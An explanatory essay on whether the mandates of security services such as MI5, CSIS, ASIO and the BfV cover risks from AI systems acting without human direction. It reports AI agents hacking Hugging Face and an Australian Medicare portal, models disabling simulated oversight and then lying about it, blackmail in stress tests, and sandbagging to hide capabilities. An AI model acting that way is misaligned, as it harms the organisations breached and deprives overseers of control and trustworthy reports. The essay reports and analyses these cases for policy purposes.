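# Security services and the risks of advanced AI: what their mandates cover and who decides

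## Security services, their mandates and the kinds of AI risk

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has worked against spies, saboteurs and terrorists for more than a century. In October 2025 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, suggested that its job might grow to include risks from AI systems themselves. In his annual speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) said that MI5 needed to look ahead to risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not predicting the kind of scenario seen in films and was on the whole optimistic about technology. But he said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, to be thinking already about what defending the realm might require in years to come.

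Whether defending the realm should come to include AI systems that escape human control depends partly on the technology and partly on what a security service is. The bodies that McCallum named do quite different jobs, and a government could give the problem to several others.

### The bodies involved

A security service collects and assesses intelligence on threats inside its own country. ASIO does this in Australia and CSIS in Canada. Most states divide related work among other organisations, and Britain's arrangement is typical enough to use as an example.

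| Kind of body | British example | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Security service | MI5 | Investigates covert threats inside the country, such as espionage and terrorism |
| Foreign intelligence agency | MI6 | Collects secrets abroad, largely from human sources |
| Signals intelligence agency | GCHQ | Collects intelligence from communications and computer networks |
| Police | Counter Terrorism Policing | Investigates crimes, arrests suspects and gathers evidence for trial |
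| Regulator | Ofcom | Enforces rules on broadcasters, telecoms firms and online platforms |
| Technical institute | AISI | Tests AI models and studies ways to keep them under control |

MI5 and MI6 differ in where they work. MI5 looks for foreign agents in Britain, while MI6 recruits agents overseas. GCHQ differs from both in its method, since it collects intelligence from signals, wherever they travel. MI5 differs from the police more in purpose. Its officers want to learn of a plot early, from sources they may never be able to reveal in public, and they cannot arrest anybody. They may help to uncover a ring like the six Bulgarians who spied for Russia, a case McCallum described, but it took police, prosecutors and a court to imprison the six, who are now serving a combined fifty years.

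A regulator works openly, and its rules bind every firm in a sector, not only those suspected of wrongdoing. Britain had no law specific to AI when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026 on McCallum's warning. Existing legal frameworks applied to AI depending on the context in which people used it.

Ministers launched AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications. It doesn't investigate people or enforce rules. As minister for AI, Narayan (2026) said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff. According to the House of Lords Library, one AISI team designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged as suspicious. Another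 funds research into making systems follow human intentions. AISI's staff therefore know a great deal about how models behave but, unlike MI5's, don't specialise in finding people who hide.

In practice the bodies overlap. MI5 contains the National Protective Security Authority, which advises companies and public figures on making themselves harder to attack. GCHQ contains the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which does similar work for computer systems. The AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which McCallum announced in October 2026, sits inside MI5. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime.

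### Mandate, function, power and tasking

A security service's *mandate*, or remit, is the set of matters it may lawfully work on. A statute or executive order defines it. A *function* is a task the law gives the service, such as countering espionage. A *power* is legal authority to do something the law otherwise forbids.

A security service's functions may allow it to investigate a threat without giving it the power to use every method of doing so. Suppose MI5 officers suspect that an engineer at a defence company is selling drawings to a foreign embassy. Countering espionage is among the service's functions, so they may open an investigation, read whatever is public and talk to the engineer's managers. But they need a warrant to listen to the engineer's telephone calls, because intercepting a call without lawful authority is a crime even for intelligence officers. In Britain, a minister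 issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, has to approve it. If either refuses, the officers may continue the investigation but may not intercept the calls.

Whether an attack falls within MI5's mandate depends on the attacker's motive, even when the injuries are the same. McCallum remarked in 2025 that after an appalling act of violence it can be hard to tell whether the attacker acted for an ideology or a foreign state, which makes the attack a national security matter, or out of a private grievance or mental disturbance, which does not. Motive is an awkward test to apply to a machine.

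*Tasking* is the process by which ministers or officials tell a service which matters within its mandate come first. No service can work equally hard on everything it is allowed to investigate. *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) reports that McCallum, in an interview recording obtained by the Times, said MI5 had "finite" resources and had pared back its counter-terrorism work because of growing aggression from Russia and other states. According to Constantin's account of McCallum's speech, MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in the decade to October 2026. MI5's mandate covered both terrorism and espionage throughout, but its effort shifted towards espionage. McCallum described these as uncomfortable choices that "we" had to make, so MI5's own managers evidently set some of the priorities too.

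These terms make it possible to describe "a role for MI5 in AI" more exactly. A service could have a mandate to study AI systems that escape control but no power to enter the data centre where one is running, and its ministers could want it to prioritise Russia that year.

### Asset, tool and source of harm

A security service may be concerned about a technology because someone could steal it, an adversary could use it, or it could cause harm on its own, and AI now raises all three concerns.

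The asset most worth stealing is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies a leading model's weights and has suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it. A foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee of an AI company to take them. Such a case would resemble the theft of a jet engine design, a kind of espionage MI5 has long dealt with. McCallum spoke of a "steady stream" of attempts to lure British academics into passing technology to China, and the National Protective Security Authority already advises firms on guarding their intellectual property.

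AI can help adversaries do more, or do the same with fewer people, but security services still have an adversary to find. After the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, supporters of the Islamic State broadcast a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) cites the video as a sign of how little an armed group now needs to produce such material. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across essential national infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a notice from the London defence think tank RUSI.

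A different kind of incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts set up by the UN General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The brief's graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter on AI safety, add that agents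 from Anthropic, a rival developer, had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies.

To the affected company, such a break-in looks much like any other cyberattack. An investigator who traced this one to its source would have found a test inside an American firm, with no hostile government or terrorist group behind it.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

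*Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as in the bulletin with the artificial newsreader. The system does what its user wants, and the fault lies in the user's aim.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The standard examples are mundane. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. During training the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nobody had noticed because reaching that location had always meant collecting the coin. In another experiment, people rewarded AI systems for answers that seemed right, and the systems became better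 at convincing their human judges without becoming more accurate.

Neither failure hurt anyone, but the same gap between intended and learned aims matters more in a system that can act in the world. The House of Lords Library cites a stress test in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals at an imaginary company, and some of the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

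*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. The UN panel requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues require that the system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face incident does not meet this stricter definition, because people stopped it. The panel made the narrower claim that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system, this time outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

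The coin experiment shows that misalignment can exist without loss of control. Control can also be lost when the AI system is doing what someone wants. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people ought to have less control over such systems. That would be both misuse and loss of control, and a security service would have a human suspect to look for.

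The report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines the people supervising it by hiding what it does, disabling a monitor or copying itself to other machines. Researchers have seen some of this behavior in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when confronted.

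*Passive* loss of control can happen without any AI system disobeying. It occurs when people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions or important functions of society, that they gradually lose control. For example, a country's banks might each hand their lending to AI systems because their rivals have done so. After ten years, nobody on the staff could explain why a loan was refused or run the business by hand, even though every system had done what its owners asked. The problem looks more like one for a financial regulator than for MI5, because there is no break-in to trace and no moment at which anything went wrong.

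Experts disagree about how likely the active form is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. After the break-in at Hugging Face five months later, the UN panel still declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

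MI5 and its counterparts abroad are used to protecting valuable technology from theft and finding people who use technology against their countries, even if AI gives them more of this work. Their role is disputed when an AI system causes harm on its own, with no spy, terrorist or foreign government directing it.

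## What "national security" means in the laws that govern these services

Whether MI5 may investigate an AI system that nobody directs depends first on the wording of its statute. The British Parliament gave MI5 the job of protecting "national security" but never defined the term. Canadian, Australian and German legislators instead listed the kinds of threat their services may investigate. An undefined term can still have limits, and some items on a complete list can be open to very broad interpretation.

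### Britain's Security Service Act

The *Security Service Act 1989* sets out MI5's functions in one section. Section 1(1) places the service under the authority of the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary. It begins "There shall continue to be a Security Service" because MI5 had already existed for eighty years without a statute.

Section 1(2) gives MI5's main function as "the protection of national security". After the words "in particular", it lists several threats: espionage, terrorism and sabotage, the work of foreign powers' agents, and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". The words "in particular" make these examples, so MI5 may lawfully work on a threat that isn't listed, provided that it is a threat to national security. If Parliament had written "that is to say" instead, MI5 would have needed an amendment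 to work on any threat outside the list.

The item about parliamentary democracy includes political and industrial means, such as campaigning and striking, which are usually lawful. A group that uses only lawful methods can therefore still fall within MI5's remit under this item, but only if the people involved intend to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. A rail strike for higher pay that halts the country for a week does not qualify, however much damage it does.

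Section 1(3) also requires MI5 to safeguard the country's "economic well-being", but only against threats from the "actions or intentions" of people outside the British Islands, which are the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. It covers almost any serious economic damage those people might cause. If a group abroad planned to disable the system through which British banks settle their payments, MI5 could investigate under this subsection, whether or not anyone regarded the plan as a national security matter. It could not use the same subsection to investigate a London bank whose reckless lending might do equal harm.

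As Parliament first passed it, section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* ended there. In 1996 Parliament added section 1(4), under which MI5 acts "in support of" the police and other law enforcement agencies in preventing and detecting serious crime. The *Security Service Act 1996* also provided for arrangements to co-ordinate MI5's work with theirs. MI5 can therefore help the police against a heroin-smuggling ring that poses no danger to the state, although it cannot take the case over. (A short section 1(5), added later, borrows its meaning of "prevention" and "detection" from another statute.)

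The addition is a clue to the meaning of section 1(2). If "national security" had already covered ordinary serious crime, Parliament would hardly have needed a separate function for it. The term is open-ended, but legislators evidently thought it had limits.

### Closed lists in Canada, Australia and Germany

CSIS works under the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985), which the Canadian Parliament first passed in 1984. Section 2 defines "threats to the security of Canada". The definition uses "means" where the British Act has "in particular", and so the four paragraphs that follow are the whole of it:

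- espionage or sabotage against Canada or harmful to its interests, and activities that support either;
- foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are secret, deceptive or threatening to somebody;
- activities in support of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective, in Canada or abroad;
- covert unlawful acts meant to undermine the constitutional system of government, and activities aimed at its violent overthrow.

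The definition excludes "lawful advocacy, protest or dissent", unless people carry it on together with one of the listed activities. CSIS may not open a file on a lawful march against a pipeline unless the organisers are secretly working for a foreign government against Canada's interests. In its account of the Act, CSIS describes these limits as strict and says that information it collects under its main investigative authority must concern people or organisations suspected of threatening Canada's security. The section of British law that sets out MI5's functions has no such exclusion.

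In Australia, ASIO collects intelligence relevant to "security", as defined in section 4 of the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* (version in force in November 2024). Security means protecting the country and its people from espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, the promotion of violence between communities, attacks on the defence system, and foreign interference. It also means protecting "territorial and border integrity from serious threats" and meeting Australia's responsibilities to other countries in any of these matters.

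Most of the six have their own definitions, which do much to limit the remit. For example, activities count as an attack on the defence system only if they are both intended and likely to obstruct the armed forces or other defence work. Foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power. The provision on borders is the least specific part of the definition about the source of danger, since it refers to "serious threats" without describing who or what might pose them. Like its Canadian counterpart, the Australian statute protects lawful protest. It provides that exercising the right to advocacy, protest or dissent does not by itself count as prejudicial to security.

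Only a legislature can change a closed list. The *Australian Security Intelligence Organization Act 1979* as first passed listed subversion and terrorism, but the current definition uses neither term.

Germany's domestic service is the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV, Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution). The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed a major reform of the law governing the BfV on 13 November 2026, but this paragraph describes the earlier Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetz. Under section 3, the BfV collects and evaluates information on four subjects. The most important is "efforts" against the free democratic basic order, meaning the core of the constitution, such as free elections, independent courts and human rights, or against the existence or security of the Federation or one of its states. The others are spying and similar activities for a foreign power,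 efforts that endanger Germany's foreign interests through violence, and efforts directed against peaceful relations between peoples. *Aufgaben und Funktionen des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz* (2022), from the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, sets out the list.

Section 4 of the statute, as reproduced in the legal database juris (*BVerfSchG*, 2005), defines an "effort" as politically determined and purposeful conduct, normally in or for a group. A group that derails a goods train to bring down the government is engaged in an effort, but a man who derails one to claim on his insurance is not, even though he has committed a grave crime. The BfV also needs factual indications of such an effort before it may act, a precondition discussed in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Beobachtung durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2022).

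The German states also have their own services, whose lists of tasks build on the federal one. The first task in the law that Hessen (2025) passed for its office again concerns efforts against the basic order and against the existence or security of the Federation or a state. Bavaria's statute, the *BayVSG*, refers to the federal tasks and then adds organised crime in a separate sentence. As in Britain, the service's mandate covers ordinary criminals only because legislators explicitly added them.

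### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 combines the two approaches. It gives the country's intelligence agencies the objectives of contributing to national security, to international relations and well-being, and to economic well-being, but doesn't define "national security". It lists specific harms only for intrusive activity against New Zealanders. To get a national security warrant against a citizen or permanent resident, an agency must show that the activity would help to identify, assess or protect against a listed harm, such as terrorism and violent extremism, espionage, sabotage, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or threats to important government information systems. An agency can therefore use public material to study a danger that isn't listed, but it can't get that kind of warrant to spy on a New Zealander because of it.

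The United States has no separate domestic security service. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does much of the work that MI5 does in Britain, and it is also a police force, so the agents who watch a suspected spy can arrest him too. Congress has never defined the FBI's role in a single statute like MI5's. The FBI has general authority to investigate federal crimes, while executive orders and guidelines from the attorney general set out its role against foreign spies and terrorists.

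American law comes closest to defining what such work protects in its definition of "national intelligence" in 50 U.S.C. 3003. The definition covers information, gathered at home or abroad, that concerns more than one government agency and involves threats to the country, its people, property or interests; weapons of mass destruction; or "any other matter" bearing on national or homeland security. Those last words make it at least as open as the British formula. But it defines a category of information that agencies are supposed to share, and does not authorise the FBI to investigate everything in that category.

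| Country | Protected interests | Dangers covered | Closed list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National security; economic well-being | Espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to undermine democracy, among others; for the economy, people outside the British Islands | No |
| Canada | The security of Canada | Espionage and sabotage; covert or threatening foreign influence; political violence; covert or violent attacks on the constitutional system | Yes |
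| Australia | The country, its people and its borders | Six kinds of hostile activity; "serious threats" to territory and borders | Yes, with one broad item |
| Germany (before the 2026 reform) | The democratic order; the existence and security of the Federation and states; foreign interests; peace between peoples | Politically determined efforts; activities for a foreign power | Yes |
| New Zealand | National security; international relations and well-being; economic well-being | No list for the agencies' objectives; specified harms for national security warrants against New Zealanders | Only for those warrants |
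| United States | The country, its people, property and interests | Threats, weapons of mass destruction and "any other matter" bearing on security | No |

### The Rehman case

When a statute doesn't define "national security", someone other than the legislature has to decide what it covers. The leading British case is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

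Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani national, came to Britain in 1993 to work as a minister of religion in Oldham. In December 1998 the Home Secretary refused him permission to stay indefinitely and gave notice that he intended to deport him in the interests of national security. MI5 had assessed that Rehman and his followers were unlikely to commit violence in Britain. But it believed that he was supporting terrorism in the Indian subcontinent through an Islamist organisation, and that he was partly responsible for an increase in the number of British Muslims who had received militant training.

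Rehman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence without the appellant present, and won. The commission held that a person offends against national security by engaging in, promoting or encouraging violence "targeted at" the United Kingdom, its system of government or its people. It also assessed each allegation separately and found that the Home Secretary had not proved them to the high standard it thought necessary. The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points.

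In the Lords, Rehman's lawyer used MI5's statute to argue for the narrow meaning. He said that because the Home Secretary had acted on MI5's recommendation, the grounds for deportation could extend no further than MI5's functions in section 1(2). But all five judges sided with the Court of Appeal. Lord Slynn said a threat did not have to be direct or immediate, as long as a person's conduct created "a real possibility" of harm to the United Kingdom. An attack on another state might cause such harm indirectly, he said, given how fast people, goods and messages now moved and how sophisticated terrorists' methods had become. He added that the state did not have to wait for the harm to happen, but that a minister could not treat every reason for wanting someone deported as a matter of national security.

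Lord Hoffmann saw no difficulty in defining national security, which he said was "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". Judges decide what the term means because that is a question of law, but whether something is in the interests of national security is a question of policy, which the constitution leaves to ministers. He relied on a 1960s case in which campaigners for nuclear disarmament had conspired to enter an air force base and stop the bombers taking off. They wanted to argue in court that Britain would be safer without nuclear weapons, but the courts refused to consider this because governments decide how to arm the country.

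He favoured deference partly because ministers have access to secret information and expert advice. He also thought that, because a mistake about security may seriously harm the public, people would accept the consequences only if they had elected the decision-makers and could remove them. The commission could still reject a minister's view that had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister could hold, and it could decide for itself whether a deported man would face torture. Lord Steyn added that national security was not beyond the competence of the courts, and that under the Human Rights Act judges might have to ask whether an interference with somebody's rights was necessary.

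Rehman's case went back to the commission for a fresh decision. The ruling didn't settle what MI5 may investigate, because the judges were interpreting the Immigration Act 1971. But MI5's governing Act also uses the phrase "national security", and neither Act defines it. A court deciding whether a new danger fell within section 1(2) would probably begin with Rehman, and would be slow to overrule a Home Secretary who had evidence of a real possibility of harm to Britain.

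Later judges have largely kept to that approach when assessing danger, but have been more willing to reject the measures governments take in response. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), most of the House of Lords judges accepted the government's assessment that there was a public emergency. But the court held, by eight to one, that the detention law was incompatible with human rights, partly because it left British suspects who posed a similar danger free. In 2021 the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, relied on Rehman in the case of Shamima Begum, who had lost her British citizenship after travelling to join the Islamic State. It criticised the Court of Appeal for preferring its own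 view of what national security required to the Home Secretary's.

### Why legislators leave the term open or close the list

The case for an open term is that dangers change faster than statutes. Nobody drafting the British Act in 1989 could have foreseen foreign governments spreading false stories through social media. Under an open definition, MI5 and its ministers need only ask whether such a campaign threatens national security. Lord Slynn's remarks about modern travel and communications also support leaving the term open.

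The argument is weaker than it first appears, because a good closed list describes conduct without specifying the technology used. CSIS can investigate the same campaign under a paragraph from 1984 because the campaign is foreign-influenced, deceptive and harmful to Canada. New tools seldom put a threat outside a list of this kind. A danger from a new kind of source might fall outside it if it involved no spying, foreign influence or political motive.

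Closed lists are more a response to past abuse. In the 1970s officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which then did security work, burned a barn and secretly copied the membership list of a lawful political party, the Parti Québécois. A public inquiry recommended a separate civilian service with limits set in statute, and Parliament created CSIS. Germany had a far worse precedent. In an anniversary history, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (2020) recalls that its founders in 1950 had no practical experience of protecting a constitution in a democracy and were sure only that the law had to rule out another Gestapo. The Western Allies had also demanded a strict separation between police and intelligence work.

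German law sets separate limits on what the BfV may investigate and how. Poscher and Rusteberg, in *Die Aufgabe des Verfassungsschutzes*, note that the statute follows police law in distinguishing tasks from powers. They also observe that lawyers seldom discuss the service's task explicitly, perhaps because the statute seems to settle it so easily.

The 2026 reform, which gives the services new operational powers, made that discussion public. Rath (2026), in *BND und Verfassungsschutz*, reports that two opposition parties from opposite ends of politics, the AfD and the Left, warned of a new "secret police". Other critics were more worried about vague definitions. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil-liberties group, objected that new and imprecise categories of threat would give the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, a boundless remit in any matter with some connection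 abroad. The same group had coordinated the constitutional complaints over Bavaria's and Hesse's laws. Those complaints helped to prompt the reform, according to Görlitz (2026) in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*.

Germany's newspaper publishers' association, the BDZV, made a similar complaint about the BfV. The government's draft would let the service treat a movement as significant enough to watch even if its members committed no crimes. The BDZV objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des BMI zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* that factors as vague as the movement's "potential for action" might then be enough, which could bring peaceful groups under observation.

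A closed list gives an inspector or judge something definite to check, because an officer who opens a file must be able to name the item it falls under. In Britain, an officer can much more easily cite "national security". But as these objections show, a closed list restrains a service only as far as its wording is narrow, and "detrimental to the interests of Canada" could describe a great many things.

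Australian law adds a safeguard that depends less on definitions. The minister who directs ASIO can override its head's opinion on whether collecting intelligence on a particular person is relevant to security, but only by issuing a written direction with reasons. Copies go to the prime minister and to the inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies, so there is a record if the minister stretches the meaning of "security".

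### Protecting the state and protecting the people

"National security" can mean the security of the state or the safety of the people who live in it. The state is secure if its government, constitution and territory survive and its institutions work. A bomb in a crowded parliament threatens both the state and the people. But a well-organised coup might overthrow the constitution without killing anyone, and contaminated food could kill thousands without disrupting the government.

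German law has traditionally put the state first. Section 4 defines an effort against the "security" of the Federation as one aimed at seriously impairing the ability of the Federation, the states or their institutions to function. Protecting individuals from danger is mainly a job for the police. The ministers who promoted the 2026 reform described its purpose more broadly. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told the Bundestag that protecting the constitution meant protecting democracy, and described the reform as protecting "country, population and democracy". He said that if the BfV learned of a planned bombing, it should be able to defuse or replace the explosive. Clara Bünger of the Left argued that such plans would let an intelligence service do what only the police may do.

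The British Act names parliamentary democracy but does not mention the population. Lord Hoffmann included the population in Rehman, when he defined national security as the security of the country "and its people". Three years later, in the case about detention without trial, he differed from his colleagues by insisting on a distinction between the nation and the lives of its members. The human rights treaty at issue allowed exceptional measures in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation". He accepted that terrorists could kill many people, but he did not believe that they threatened the nation's institutions or its existence as a community. He was interpreting that phrase, not "national security", and it governed a power much more drastic than opening an investigation. A danger may therefore be serious enough for MI5 to study without justifying emergency powers.

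A law that requires a security service to protect the people doesn't make the service responsible for every danger to them. ASIO protects Australians from a specified set of dangers, which doesn't include accidental food poisoning. The British Act has no such list. If contaminated food were killing thousands of people in Britain, the security of the population would plainly be at stake, but whether MI5 had a role would depend on whether an accident can be a "threat".

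## Whether a threat needs someone who intends it

In everyday English a flood can be a threat, but people who work in security usually use *threat* only for a danger that comes from someone with both the intention and the ability to do harm. They call a danger that nobody intends, such as a flood, an epidemic or an industrial accident, a *hazard*. Contaminated food is a threat if a blackmailer poisoned it and a hazard if the contamination came from dirty factory pipes, even if the harm is the same.

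Whether someone intends a threat affects how officials estimate its likelihood. The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could seriously disrupt the country, divides risks into malicious and non-malicious. For the 2023 edition, officials judged the likelihood of malicious risks by weighing attackers' intentions, their abilities and the vulnerability of their targets. For non-malicious risks, they used data, modelling and expert analysis. A national power cut can belong to either category, because one entry describes a failure of the electricity grid and another describes a cyberattack on it.

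An AI agent that caused the same power cut while carrying out an unrelated task would be hard to classify. It would have broken into the grid's computers as an attacker does, but nobody would have wanted it to.

### The argument from intent

The case for keeping such an incident away from a security service runs as follows:

1. A security service may investigate only threats.
2. A threat requires someone who intends harm.
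3. AI systems have no intentions of the kind that spies and terrorists have.
4. Harm that an AI system causes without human direction is therefore a hazard.
5. Hazards are the business of regulators and emergency planners, so the harm falls outside the service's mandate.

The argument is strong in Germany, where the statute comes close to requiring intent outright. It is much weaker in Britain.

### What the statutes require

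The British Act doesn't expressly confine MI5 to threats. The word appears only in the list of examples that follows "in particular". Read literally, the Act would let MI5 protect national security from a hazard that nobody intends. A judge might hesitate to go that far, because the examples all involve people acting for a purpose, and courts often read general words in the light of the examples beside them.

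The government's vocabulary gives the literal reading some support. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document called the National Security Risk Assessment, which covers floods and pandemics as well as terrorism. Officials evidently think that a hazard can endanger national security, but they haven't concluded that MI5 should investigate floods.

The British Act specifies intention where its drafters wanted to require it. Its item on parliamentary democracy covers only actions "intended to" overthrow or undermine that democracy. The ordinary meanings of espionage, terrorism and sabotage also imply a purpose. Under a separate statute, the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit sabotage by causing damage recklessly, but only if they are acting for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country.

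By contrast, MI5's function of safeguarding the economy covers threats from the "actions or intentions" of persons outside the British Islands, so an action may be enough without harmful intent. In British statutes, "persons" normally includes companies. If an American developer carelessly released an AI system that crippled British banks, the release would be an action by a person abroad, and the subsection does not require the developer to have intended harm. No court has tested this reading, but it follows the wording closely.

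The *Rehman* judgment also weakened the link between national security and hostile intent, because Lord Slynn's test, whether there is a real possibility of harm, is about consequences. But the Home Secretary's case depended on people who intended violence, not on an accident.

In Canada, most items on the closed list of threats include a purpose. Violence, for example, must serve a political, religious or ideological objective. The paragraph on foreign influence is looser, because activities can be "detrimental to the interests of Canada" without anyone intending harm. But the activities must also be clandestine, deceptive or threatening, and deception usually requires intent.

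Australian law treats intention differently for different kinds of threat. Politically motivated violence includes acts of violence or unlawful harm that are "intended or likely to achieve a political ...", so likelihood can take the place of intention. The provision on territory and borders mentions no purpose, but it would not cover an AI system running out of control in a hospital's computers, because that does not threaten the border.

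The German definition of an "effort" is the strictest, because the conduct must be political as well as purposeful. An AI agent may well pursue a goal, but that does not make its conduct political. An agent acting without direction is outside the BfV's four subjects unless a foreign power is behind it.

### Whether an AI system can be an adversary

McCallum acknowledged in 2025 that AI might never "mean" harm. A year later, according to Constantin, he spoke of "an actor which is smarter than we are". The two remarks are consistent if an adversary does not have to be malicious.

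Intending can mean wishing somebody harm or choosing steps to reach a goal. There is little reason to attribute ill will to AI agents, but they do choose steps to reach goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits, and needn't decide whether it has a mind.

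The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a system that conceals what it does. The cracks in a dam stay where they are during an inspection, but an AI system might underperform on a test to hide what it can do, a possibility the House of Lords Library describes as "sandbagging". An inspector who relied on that test would be misled into approving the system. She would do better to test without warning, compare the results with independent evidence and treat a spotless record with some suspicion, as counter-intelligence officers already do.

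This is a good reason to borrow MI5's methods or some of its staff, but a weaker one for thinking that the matter falls within its mandate. Tax cheats and burglars also plan and conceal, but that does not make them a national security concern, because the harm must also be of the right kind. Legislators would usually also have to extend the law to cover non-human sources, since references to "persons" and groups do not naturally include software. The British provision on parliamentary democracy is an exception, because it covers "actions intended to" overthrow democracy without specifying whose actions. A court that accepted Dennett's view could apply those words to an AI system, although that would be a bold ruling.

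### Whether hazards already belong to someone else

Investigators often cannot tell a threat from a hazard until they have done much of their work. An engineer who finds an intruder in a power company's network sees commands and stolen passwords, but not a motive. The intruder could be a Russian intelligence officer, a criminal gang or an AI agent that somebody had given a different task. A security service that reasonably suspects a foreign government may begin an investigation, even if it later finds that nobody intended the break-in.

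The level of suspicion a service needs to open a case varies by country. CSIS needs reasonable grounds to suspect a threat on its list, and the BfV needs factual indications. The argument from intent is therefore more useful for deciding when a service should hand a case over than for deciding whether it may open one.

It must also have somebody to hand the case to. According to the House of Lords Library, the declaration that Britain and other countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 warned of both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". Recognising the unintended danger did not settle who should respond to it. This was still unsettled in Australia in September 2026, when officials learned that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

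### The Medicare breach

The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was running it internally without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

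The agent got in between four and five in the morning. It had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data, or kept a way to get back into the server.

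OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

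The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the incident as the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to happen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a parliamentary committee that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also offers to help work out how governments and developers should respond to AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional".

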